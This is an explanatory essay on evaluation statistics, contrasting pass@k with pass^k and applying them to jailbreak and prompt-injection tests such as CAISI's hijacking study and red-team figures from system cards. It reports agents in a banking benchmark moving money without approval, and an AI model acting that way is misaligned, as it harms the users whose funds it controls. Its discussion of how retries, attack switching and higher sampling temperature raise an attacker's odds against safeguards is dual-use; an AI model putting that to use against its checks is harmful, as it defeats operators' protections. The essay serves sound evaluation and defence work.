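# From per-attempt success rates to risk under repeated attempts in AI evaluations

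## What an attempt is, and three ways to count success

In an AI evaluation, people give an AI system a set of tasks and score the results. Some evaluations measure useful skills, such as repairing faulty software. Others measure danger, such as whether a user can persuade a chatbot to help with something it should refuse. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, generate text partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed a minute later. Evaluators therefore usually report a success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded.

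That rate describes someone who tries once, and many people try again. Suppose a test finds a 5% success rate per attempt, and each attempt has that chance independently of the others. Someone who needs one success has a 40% chance of getting it in ten tries and a 99.4% chance in a hundred. Someone who needs all ten of ten tries to succeed has a chance of about one in ten trillion. A system with a 5% success rate can therefore do the task given enough tries, but nobody should rely on it to do so. If the task is breaking through a safeguard, the main concern is that the system can do it eventually.

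### Attempts, trials and budgets

An attempt is one complete try at a task or an attack, from a fresh start to a scored outcome. A thirty-message conversation that ends in one scored result is one attempt. The score should depend on what happened rather than on what the system wrote about it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that reports a booked flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether an output counts as a success.

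The per-attempt success rate, written p or pass@1, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The number of trials, n, is how many attempts the evaluator runs in the test. The attempt budget, k, is how many attempts the modelled actor is assumed to have outside the test. For example, an evaluator might run 500 trials to learn about an attacker who has ten attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same distinction between the runs an evaluator has observed and the k future attempts whose chance of success the evaluator wants to know.

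### Any success or every success

To come away with nothing, an actor has to fail every time. One failure has probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k failures in a row have probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. Every other sequence contains at least one success, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The probability that all of them succeed is simpler, because one only has to multiply p by itself:

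pass^k = p^k

At k = 1, both formulas give p. As k increases, pass@k rises towards 1 and pass^k falls towards 0, unless p is exactly 0 or 1.

If p = 0.7 and k = 3, three failures in a row have probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so pass@3 is 97.3%. Three successes in a row have probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, so pass^3 is 34.3%. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) presents these two figures as the result of empirical testing and uses them to argue that pass@k is "dangerously misleading" for agents that must work unsupervised. But the figures follow from p = 0.7 by arithmetic alone, and *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) had already calculated them for an imaginary flight-rebooking agent. The underlying point still holds, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes it too, arguing that a 70% success rate is not reliability because any given run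 may fail and nobody can predict which.

Measurements on current models show gaps just as wide. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20. Given these results, someone choosing a model for brainstorming could reasonably pick a different one from someone who needs it to do clerical work unsupervised.

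In attack studies, pass@k is usually called the attack success rate, or ASR@k. It is the share of attack goals that the attacker achieves at least once within k attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, stress that this is a fraction of goals, not of individual responses. (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.) *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead credits a jailbreak only if all k attempts succeed, which suits a researcher who wants to know whether an attack works consistently. A low score under that rule is not evidence that the safeguard is sound, because a jailbreak that works one time in twenty scores close to zero at k = 10, even though a patient attacker would often succeed with it.

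### The same number from the defender's side

Whenever an attack fails, the defence has held. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the defence holds with probability 1 − p, and it holds through all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. That is the defence's own pass^k, and it is also the quantity that the pass@k formula subtracts from 1. Hence

attacker's pass@k = 1 − defence's pass^k

A safeguard that holds on 95% of attempts has a 60% chance of holding through ten attempts, which leaves the 40% chance of at least one failure given earlier. To have a 95% chance of holding through ten attempts, it must fail only about once in 195 attempts.

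The identity also resolves a disagreement over which measure is optimistic, because the answer depends on whether success is useful or harmful. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass^k as a pessimistic bound on what a model can do, which is fair for useful work. When success means harm, pass@k is the cautious measure, and an attack's pass^k makes the defence look stronger than it is.

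*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) plots pass@k for hypothetical attacks that succeed 1%, 3% and 5% of the time. The table gives some pass@k values for those rates and for a much lower one.

| Success per attempt | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 100 tries | Tries needed for a better-than-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 693 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 69 |
| 3% | 26.3% | 95.2% | 23 |
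| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | 14 |

When k times p is small, pass@k is roughly k times p, so ten attempts at a 0.1% success rate give about a 1% chance of at least one success. The approximation becomes inaccurate as k times p nears 1, because it also counts repeat successes, which add nothing for an actor who needs only one.

### Decisions that hang on the number

The choice of measure matters most for threshold decisions, in which a company or regulator sets in advance a test result that will lead the developer to add safeguards or delay release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which refer to what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which refer directly to the likelihood and severity of harm. It recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.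 One of its examples of a risk threshold comes from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

The aviation limit is stated per flight-hour. A limit on attack success also needs a unit of exposure, the attempt, and a release rule must specify the number of attempts, k, because the result can depend on it. Suppose a rule delays release whenever an attacker has a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts. With a per-attempt success rate of p = 5%, the model passes at k = 13 (48.7%) and fails at k = 14 (51.2%).

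Real thresholds involve choices of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests before release, includes a simulated influence campaign that the model ran eight times at each difficulty level. Anthropic reported the median score at the hardest level, which describes a typical campaign. An operator who could run eight campaigns and keep the best would almost always do at least as well. Such an operator may not exist, since nobody can quietly rerun a campaign of several weeks on the same public. The scores fell within the range of the company's upper threshold for manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model was near the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated people.

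Outsiders cannot always tell where a threshold lies. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the next version of the model had not crossed the company's second biology threshold, but complained that readers need to know what higher number would have triggered it.

An analysis plan, a document fixed before testing, settles that by stating the quantity to estimate, the number of trials and the decision rule. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a cognitive science paper, includes in its plan the rule for deciding that its hypothesis has failed, along with further checks that may examine the result but may not be used to save it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that safety studies plan around the smallest effect that would be a concern, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls advance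 registration of such plans "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

A plan also shows when a study has changed what it measures. *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification* (2026), a study of personal data leaks, had committed to counting leaks that got past a final safety filter. It instead counted leaks before that filter, so it does not treat its main result as confirmatory. Switching from pass@1 to pass@10 after seeing the data would be the same kind of change.

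An estimand is the exact quantity a test is meant to estimate. "The model's success rate" is too vague to be an estimand. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark (a fixed, shared set of test tasks) from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two require different uncertainty calculations, and accuracy on the wider population is harder to estimate precisely. A usable estimand for an attack test might be the probability that an attacker with ten tries achieves a goal drawn from a stated list, as scored by a named judge.

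A confidence interval shows how far the estimate may be off. The evaluator computes this range from the data using a method that, over many repetitions of the whole test, would capture the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. Five successes in 100 trials give an estimate of 5% and, by Wilson's formula for proportions, an interval from about 2.2% to 11.2%. The pass@10 formula converts the 5% estimate to a risk of about 40%, and the interval to a range from 20% to 69%.

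### Retrying, varying and choosing

A determined actor can spend a budget of attempts in several ways, and the formulas fit some of them better than others.

The simplest way to make repeated attempts is to send the same request again. Nguyen and colleagues did this with 50 harmful requests, without rewording them or devising an attack, on Llama 2-7B, a small older model whose weights anyone can download. When they sent each request once, none of the study's three automated judges counted a success. When they sent each request 100 times, the judge built on the language model Qwen3 counted at least one success for half of the requests, while an informal check by hand found about 42%. The pass@k formula describes this kind of attempt best, provided the model samples its responses randomly.

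An actor can also change the wording or approach between attempts. Each variation then has its own chance of success, and if the actor revises in response to earlier failures, each attempt depends on the ones before it. Success depends on how the actor arranges the attempts as well as how many there are. In the same study, one attack method beat another 64% to 32% under the original settings, but lost 16% to 66% after the researchers changed the number of responses and the layout of the search.

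The actor can also produce many outputs and use only the best. This requires telling a success from a failure, an ability that pass@k assumes. An actor who picks one of ten outputs at random succeeds with probability p, the same as with a single attempt, so the other nine help only if the actor can recognize a success. A programmer with a good set of automatic checks can do this with almost no effort, while someone who asks for advice in a field they don't understand may not be able to do it at all.

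### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume that p is the same on every attempt and that the attempts are independent. Reading pass@k as an actor's real chance of success also assumes that the actor can recognise success and loses nothing by retrying.

The assumption of a constant p fails in published data. The Anthropic system card includes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning switched off, 4.86% of attempts succeeded, close to the 5% in the opening example. The attacker had 200 tries at each of 14 scenarios. If p were the same for every attempt, the formula would give a 99.995% chance of breaking any one scenario, so the attacker should have broken all 14, but only seven were broken.

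If attempts are not independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries can be lower or higher than 40%. If a model gives an identical reply every time, the chance stays at 5%. If the attacker learns from each failure, it may be much higher than 40%. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore treats near-duplicates, independently sampled variants and adaptive attacks as producing different curves, each of which describes the model under a particular attack and judge.

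Evaluators also have trouble recognizing success, because the judge makes mistakes and more attempts give it more chances to make them. If all 100 attempts fail and the judge wrongly passes each failure with an independent probability of 1%, it has a 63% chance of recording at least one success. A judge that is accurate enough for single attempts can therefore be useless for pass@100.

Finally, retries cost money, and Anthropic notes that they raise the chance of detection. If each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the attacker permanently shut out, an attacker who keeps trying until success or exclusion succeeds with probability p / (p + (1 − p)d). At p = 5% and d = 10%, that is 34%, which is lower than the 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts with no risk of exclusion.

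## HumanEval and τ-bench: any success or every success

Pass@k comes from programming, where someone can test ten candidate programs and use the one that works, and the nine failures do almost no harm. Pass^k comes from customer service, where an online shop whose agent handles one return correctly and gets nine wrong has nine angry customers.

### Programs that have to work once

*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that turns line-by-line descriptions of C++ programs into code. When the system used its most likely translation of every line, 25.6% of the programs worked. With a budget of 100 trials, each consisting of one compilation and a run on some public test cases, 44.7% worked. The paper calls the share of programs that work within a budget of B trials the "success rate at B".

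These trials were not the independent attempts that the pass@k formula assumes. The system tried candidate programs in order of estimated probability, skipped any it had already tried, and in its best versions used compiler errors to decide what to try next. On one of the two test sets, even unlimited trials could not have raised the success rate above 55.2%, because 44.8% of the programs had at least one line for which none of the system's 100 candidate translations was right.

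In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted the idea under the name pass@k and applied it to independent samples from a language model. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with several unit tests, which are short automatic checks that a program gives the right output. Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The method is still in use, though these scores are outdated.

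Most of the gain from extra attempts depended on using the unit tests to choose among them. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% when the unit tests picked the winner out of 100. When the researchers instead picked the sample to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so only about a sixth of the gain remained.

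Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, depends on the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because varied samples are worse on average but more likely to include a good one. An attack test that uses the best temperature for one attempt may therefore understate what an actor with a hundred attempts can do.

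### Customers who get one try

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent reads and edits a database while following a written policy, and a program then compares the final database with the correct one. The paper proposes pass^k for this kind of work because nobody can rerun a real customer's cancellation eight times and keep the best result.

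OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded on 61.2% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. These scores are also out of date. Because the agent ran at temperature 0, much of the variation came from the simulated customer, who worded the same request differently each time.

If every task had had the same 61.2% chance, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The measured figure was far higher because some tasks were easy and the agent solved them nearly every time. Pass^8 gives the chance that the agent correctly serves eight customers who all make the same request. If each customer's request is instead drawn at random from the benchmark, the chance of serving all eight correctly is about 2%, which is the figure a shop manager should use for mixed requests.

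### Estimating both from the same trials

Suppose an evaluator runs n trials of one task and c of them succeed. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k different items out of n. There are then C(n, k) possible groups of k trials, and C(n − c, k) of those groups contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is an estimate of pass@k:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

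Similarly, C(c, k) of the groups contain only successes, so

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If there are too few trials of the right kind to fill a group, the count on top is zero.

With n = 20 trials, c = 1 success and k = 10, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten trials, and exactly half, 92,378, leave out the one success. The estimate of pass@10 is therefore 50%. Plugging the observed success rate of 5% into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives about 40%. The estimate of pass^10 is zero because no group of ten trials contains only successes.

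Both estimators are unbiased, which means that each one's average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true value. Any group of k trials chosen without looking at the results is k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The pass@k estimator averages over all such groups, so its expected value is the same as for a single group. The groups overlap, but this affects only the noise. The same argument works for pass^k, with successes in place of failures.

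On a benchmark, the evaluator applies the estimator to each task and then averages over tasks. Averaging first can greatly overstate the success rate. Putting Codex's average of 28.8% through the formula with k = 100 would give almost 100%, but the measured figure was 70.2%. The two differ because some problems were much harder for the model than others. Chen and colleagues give three examples on which a single sample succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even with 100 attempts, the model would solve the last of these only 39% of the time.

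The numbers of groups can be very large (C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58), so software instead multiplies the factors 1 − k/i for i from n − c + 1 to n and subtracts the product from 1. In the example with one success, the only factor is 1 − 10/20, so the answer is again 50%.

### Why plugging in the rate gives too little

If p is 5%, the true pass@10 is 40.1%, so plugging in happened to give the right answer in the example, and the unbiased estimator's 50% was too high. The bias of plugging in appears when we average over all the results that the 20 trials could have produced. Here are those results for p = 5% and k = 10.

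| Successes in 20 trials | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass@10 | Estimate from plugging in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 76.3% | 65.1% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 89.5% | 80.3% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 95.7% or more | 89.3% or more |
| Average over all results | | 40.1% | 33.6% |

Plugging in the observed rate gives an answer that is 6.5 percentage points too low on average, because pass@k rises steeply at small p and then flattens. Errors of the same size in p therefore don't cancel. Observing a rate of 10% instead of 5% raises the answer by 25 points, while observing a rate of zero lowers it by 40. Chen and colleagues describe the mistake as drawing k results from the n recorded trials with replacement, so that the same failure can be drawn several times, which makes drawing the success less likely.

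The bias shrinks as n grows. With 100 trials instead of 20, it is about 1.4 points.

The same shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, because p^k curves upwards. If p = 0.7 and an evaluator runs three trials, plugging in the observed success rate gives an average pass^3 of 48%, when the true value is 34.3%. The shortcut therefore makes a system look better than it is under both metrics, by overstating a useful agent's reliability with pass^k and understating an attacker's chance of success on a security test with pass@k.

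The unbiased estimator requires n to be at least k, because it relies on choosing k different trials from the n that were run. Estimating the result for k larger than n requires a model of how p varies between tasks.

Setting n equal to k is allowed but gives a noisy estimate. All the trials then form a single group, so a task scores 0 if every trial fails and 1 if any trial succeeds. With p = 5% and ten trials, the true pass@10 is 40%, but the evaluator will report 0% about 60% of the time and 100% the rest of the time. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is 49 percentage points. It falls to 32 points with 20 trials and to about 10 with 200, the number Chen and colleagues ran on each problem. Averaging over 25 tasks like this one, with ten trials each, would also reduce it to about 10 points.

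### Two objections to pass@k

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) want evaluators to stop using pass@k to rank reasoning models. They ran models 80 times on each question of four mathematics contests and counted the trials each measure needed before its ranking settled. On two of the contests, the best version of pass@k needed about 70 and 49 trials on average, while their own measure needed about 44 and 27.

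Their measure is Bayesian. They start by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then update on the results, so a question with c successes in n trials gets an estimated rate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). The measure also gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability, given the starting assumption. The researchers advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. When models have the same number of trials, the measure always ranks them in the same order as their plain success rates.

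In their ranking experiment, Hariri and colleagues judged every measure against a "gold standard", the ranking by average success over all 80 trials, which is the pass@1 ranking. They showed that pass@k is a slow way to recover that ranking. But someone who asks which model would most help an attacker with 100 attempts needs the pass@100 ranking, which can differ from the pass@1 ranking no matter how many trials anyone runs. The objection therefore applies to ranking models by average performance and has little force against using pass@k for questions about misuse.

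Their complaint about noise when k is close to n applies to both, as does their demand for a stated uncertainty, but they overstate how hard that uncertainty is to calculate. They object that pass@k has no closed-form variance and that evaluators must use heavy computation instead. For a single task with independent trials, the binomial distribution gives the variance for any assumed p, and I used it to calculate the standard deviations of 49, 32 and 10 points above. Converting both ends of an interval for p also gives an interval for pass@k. The uncertainty is harder to calculate for a benchmark whose tasks all have different success rates.

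Hariri and colleagues' remedy needs care in a misuse test. Suppose that an attack fails in all 20 trials. If every success rate is assumed equally likely beforehand, the estimated rate is 1/22, or 4.5%, and the estimated chance of at least one success in ten further attempts is 32%. These estimates come almost entirely from the starting assumption, under which attacks succeed half the time on average. That is a strange assumption for a safeguard that blocks almost everything, though it may be reasonable for contest mathematics. The method also allows other starting assumptions, such as one based on results from an earlier version of the model, and a misuse test would need one of these.

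The second objection is about what users want. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" and argues that users who get one good result out of ten from an agent conclude that it is junk. Brooker thinks pass^k is the better measure for them, particularly because their work often has several steps that must all succeed.

This is true for users but mostly doesn't apply to attackers, who need only one success. Brooker makes an exception for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no human in the loop. An automated attack with a clear signal of success fits that exception fairly well.

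One part of Brooker's argument, that some value of k will make almost anything look good, does carry over to safeguards. A large enough k will make any safeguard look broken unless the attack's success rate is exactly zero. An evaluator who reports success within 1,000 attempts should therefore have a reason to think that the attacker gets 1,000 attempts.

### One dataset, two opposite rankings

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gives a current example in which the choice of measure reverses the result. In 25 of its 50 banking tasks, the agent works with a simulated bank employee who supplies information, approves payments and sometimes changes the instructions. Four models each attempted every task eight times, and the table gives their results on those 25 tasks. The chance of at least one success in two attempts is calculated from the published rates as 2 × pass@1 − pass^2.

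| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of two (pass@2) | At least one of eight (pass@8) | All eight (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 58.4% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 48.7% | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 52.7% | 76% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 57.0% | 88% | 0% |

From best to worst, the models rank Grok, Gemini, Opus, Sol by pass@8 and in the reverse order by pass^8. Grok solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while Sol solved 14 at least once and five all eight times. Sol has a higher success rate than Grok on a single attempt, but Grok is more likely to solve a task at least once as soon as each gets two attempts.

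Pass@1 could not have predicted this. Gemini and Grok both succeeded on 73 out of 200 attempts, but they differ by 12 points on pass@8 because their successes were spread differently over the tasks. Sol's successes were concentrated, with none on 11 of the tasks, so extra attempts helped it little.

A bank should look at pass^8, because an agent's failed attempts there leave real damage. On nine tasks that Rupawalla audited for approvals, agents moved money without approval or in the wrong amount in 41 attempts (none of them by Grok). The benchmark resets its simulated bank after each attempt, which a real bank can't do. Someone who wants to know which of these tasks a model can do at all, given several fresh tries and a way to check the result, should look at pass@8.

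Neither column is precise. With n and k both equal to eight, each task scores 0 or 1, and one task is worth four percentage points. Four of Grok's 22 solved tasks rest on a single success in eight attempts. Without those four successes, its pass@8 would have been 72%, level with Opus. Grading also adds some noise. When a model judge graded the same 32 attempts twice, its verdicts on whether the task was complete differed for two of them. At k = 8, one changed verdict can change a task's score. The complete reversal is striking, but the order of the middle two models could easily change on a rerun.

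### Whose success a security test counts

In HumanEval, τ-bench and Bank-World, success means that the model did useful work. On a security test, success could mean that the attack worked or that the defence held, so pass^k can't be interpreted until the evaluator says which.

*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 35 scenarios in areas such as email, customer support and marketing, most of which include an attempt to manipulate the agent. A run passes if all of the scenario's security conditions hold at the end, so the pass rate measures the defender's success. In a comparison of nine models, pass^1 was 72.2% and pass^5 was 59.6%.

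The second figure means that the defence held in all five attempts in about 60% of cases, though someone used to attack studies might read it as the share in which all five attacks worked. An attacker with five tries therefore succeeded at least once in the other 40.4%. If every model had been equally vulnerable in every scenario, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in 80.4% of cases, so the failures must cluster in particular scenarios and models. This is clearest in the scenarios with poisoned email, where the defence held on 51.5% of single attempts and through all five attempts 42.9% of the time.

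The figures 41.1% and 40.4% are also easy to confuse, but they are close only by coincidence. The headline result of Aleksandrov and colleagues is an attack success rate of 41.1% when a simulated user takes part in the conversation, up from 26.9% without one. That 41.1% is a per-attempt rate for 14 models, whereas the 40.4% is the chance of at least one success in five attempts for the nine-model group, whose per-attempt rate was 27.8%.

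The reported attack success rate is the share of all runs that did not pass, so it can include failures that involved no attack. A few of the scenarios are ordinary requests, such as a properly verified customer asking for a refund, and the security conditions can require an action as well as forbid one. If an agent wrongly refused a required refund, that run would add to the attack success rate.

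## Prompt-injection tests that let the attacker try again

A prompt injection succeeds when an agent follows an attacker's hidden instruction, in an email for example, as though the user had given it. An attacker who can send one such email can usually send 25. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports tests of how much repeated attempts help an attacker. CAISI tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. In each scenario, the agent encountered an attack while doing an ordinary job for its user. The attacks had five goals, ranging from sending an innocuous email to holding the user's files to ransom. Their average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times.

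If every attack had had a 57% chance on every attempt, the probability of 25 failures in a row would have been about one in 1.5 billion, and the average success rate over 25 attempts would have been almost exactly 100%. Some of the attacks must therefore have had a very low success rate. An attack that works on 6.2% of single attempts has an 80% chance of working at least once in 25, so at least some were at or below that level. The simplest set of rates that fits both averages is 71% for four of the goals and zero for the fifth, though the real rates were surely less uniform.

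CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately, partly because some goals are much more harmful than others. The attack that stole files succeeded less often than most but would have done far more damage than a stray email. Separate results matter even more when attackers can retry, because retrying raises low success rates proportionally more than high ones. Over 25 independent attempts, a 1% success rate grows to 22%, while a 71% rate can only grow to 100%.

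### Why an average rate overstates the risk

The gap between 80% and 100% comes from the shape of the pass@k formula. As p increases, 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply and then flattens, because raising p adds little when the attacker already succeeds at a task within a few tries. The second derivative, −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k − 2), is negative whenever k is at least 2 and p is below 1. The curve is therefore concave, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points lies below it.

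Two tasks with different values of p are two points on the curve, and their average pass@k is the height of the midpoint of the straight line between them. Putting their average p through the formula gives the point on the curve directly above that midpoint. The same holds for any number of tasks (Jensen's inequality), so converting an average rate overstates the average risk whenever p varies from task to task.

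Suppose an attack works 9.9% of the time on one task and 0.1% of the time on another, for an average of 5%.

| Attempts | Task with p = 9.9% | Task with p = 0.1% | True average | Formula applied to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 64.7% | 1.0% | 32.9% | 40.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 54.8% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 81.6% | over 99.9% |

The formula's estimate is 7 percentage points too high at ten attempts and 45 points too high at a hundred. After a hundred attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded at the easy task, so further attempts on it add almost nothing to the average risk. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the hard task, whose per-attempt success rate is a fiftieth of the average per-attempt rate.

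If the attempts on each task are independent, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, with the average p, gives an upper limit on the average pass@k. The lower limit is the average p itself, reached when every task has a p of either 0 or 1, so that retrying never changes the result. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the company reported that 1.4% of the attacks the model encountered succeeded with its improved safeguards. A reader could easily mistake this for the chance of at least one success within 100 attempts, which could be anywhere from 1.4% to 76% if the attempts in each environment are independent.

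Because of the same curvature, plugging in a noisy estimate of one task's rate gives an answer that is too low on average. Here the true rates differ across tasks, as they did for Codex on HumanEval, and averaging them first hides the hard tasks.

The simple formula with the average p is exact for an attacker who moves to a new, randomly drawn target after every attempt, as it is for the shop with mixed requests in τ-bench. With the two tasks above, an attacker who makes 100 attempts on randomly drawn users has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. If all 100 attempts have to target one particular user, the chance is 54.8% on average and depends almost entirely on which task that user has given the agent. The analysis plan has to specify which of these attackers the test is about.

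### What counted as an attempt

Anthropic's system cards report success at several attempt budgets, but an attempt has meant different things in them.

For Anthropic's November 2025 card on Claude Opus 4.5, the security company Gray Swan took attacks that expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had refined against leading models, and kept those that worked on several models. Each attempt used one attack from this fixed pool. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The card has one chart for prompt injections alone and another that also includes jailbreaks and other direct attacks, and The Decoder does not specify which chart its figures come from.

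Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen. The attacker was Gray Swan's automated tool, Shade, which had 200 attempts at each goal and could adapt its attack from one attempt to the next.

The main external test in Anthropic's July 2026 card on Claude Opus 5 again used a fixed pool, this time of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. By the September card on Claude Fable 5.1, the pool had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. (Fable 5.1 has since had a successor, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.)

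The last column of the table shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Model tested | What an attempt was | One attempt | Within k attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | Repeat of one attack | 57% | 80% in 25 | 100% |
| Opus 4.5 | Attack from a fixed pool | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | Attack from a fixed pool | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
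| Opus 4.6, no safeguards | Move by an adaptive attacker | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, with safeguards | Move by an adaptive attacker | 9.7% | 57.1% in 200 | 100% |
| Opus 5 | Attack from a fixed pool | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | Attack from a fixed pool | 0.1% | 1.0% in 15 | 1.5% |

The formula's prediction is too high in every row, but by very different amounts. For Opus 4.5 it is nearly right at ten attempts and far off at a hundred. A constant success rate of 4.0% per attempt would produce the 33.6% at ten attempts, but a rate of only 1.0% would produce the 63% at a hundred. The implied rate falls because the scenarios in which the first few attempts fail are mostly the hard ones. The beta-binomial model can describe this fall because it gives each task its own p.

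Variation between tasks hardly matters when k times p is small for every task, because pass@k is then close to k times p, and averaging before or after multiplying by k gives the same answer. The Opus 5 card also has an example where this no longer holds. Attacks from the same pool on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within 15, while the formula predicts 38% within 15. Anthropic points out that one attempt against Sol succeeded more often than 15 did against Opus 5. That comparison uses unequal k, and it is fair only because the extra attempts put Anthropic's own model at a disadvantage.

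For Fable 5.1, the gap is due to rounding. Gray Swan's runs produced five successes in 7,124, a rate of 0.07%, which the card rounds to 0.1%. With 0.07%, the formula gives exactly the published figures of 0.7% within ten attempts and 1.0% within 15. This agreement is weak evidence that p was constant, because five successes are too few to show much about how p varies. The card's breakdown suggests that it does vary. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 4.1% of cases where the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% of coding cases and none of the cases where it used other tools.

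The result also depends on the pool. Opus 5's risk within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% when Anthropic reported on the model in September. Between the two reports, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and it now ran the test with classifiers that can pass a request to an older model. The cards don't show how much each change contributed. In the September test, Fable 5.1 had a risk of 1.0%, almost 80% lower than Opus 5's. Comparing that 1.0% with Opus 5's July figure would make the reduction look like only 50%.

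An attacker who switches between attacks can be much more likely to succeed than one who repeats the same attack, even if the average success rate per attempt is the same. Suppose that half the available attacks work 10% of the time in a given scenario and the other half never work. An attacker who picks one at random and repeats it 100 times has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, because half the time the chosen attack never works. An attacker who picks again at random before each attempt has a 5% chance each time, and a 99.4% chance over 100 attempts. Repeating each attack, as CAISI did, is therefore a mild test of persistence, because a real attacker would probably try something else after ten failures.

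### A few weak scenarios

The Opus 5 card also reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once. In the computer-use test, Shade had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. When the model used extended thinking (reasoning at length before it acts) and had no additional safeguards, 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario.

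If all 14 scenarios had shared the 0.54% rate, the attacker would have had a 66% chance of breaking each one and would probably have broken about nine. Instead, one scenario had a rate of 7.5% and the other 13 had no successes, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe any of them. For a company deciding on release, the important fact is that the agent is vulnerable in one of the 14 scenarios, and the next step is to find out why.

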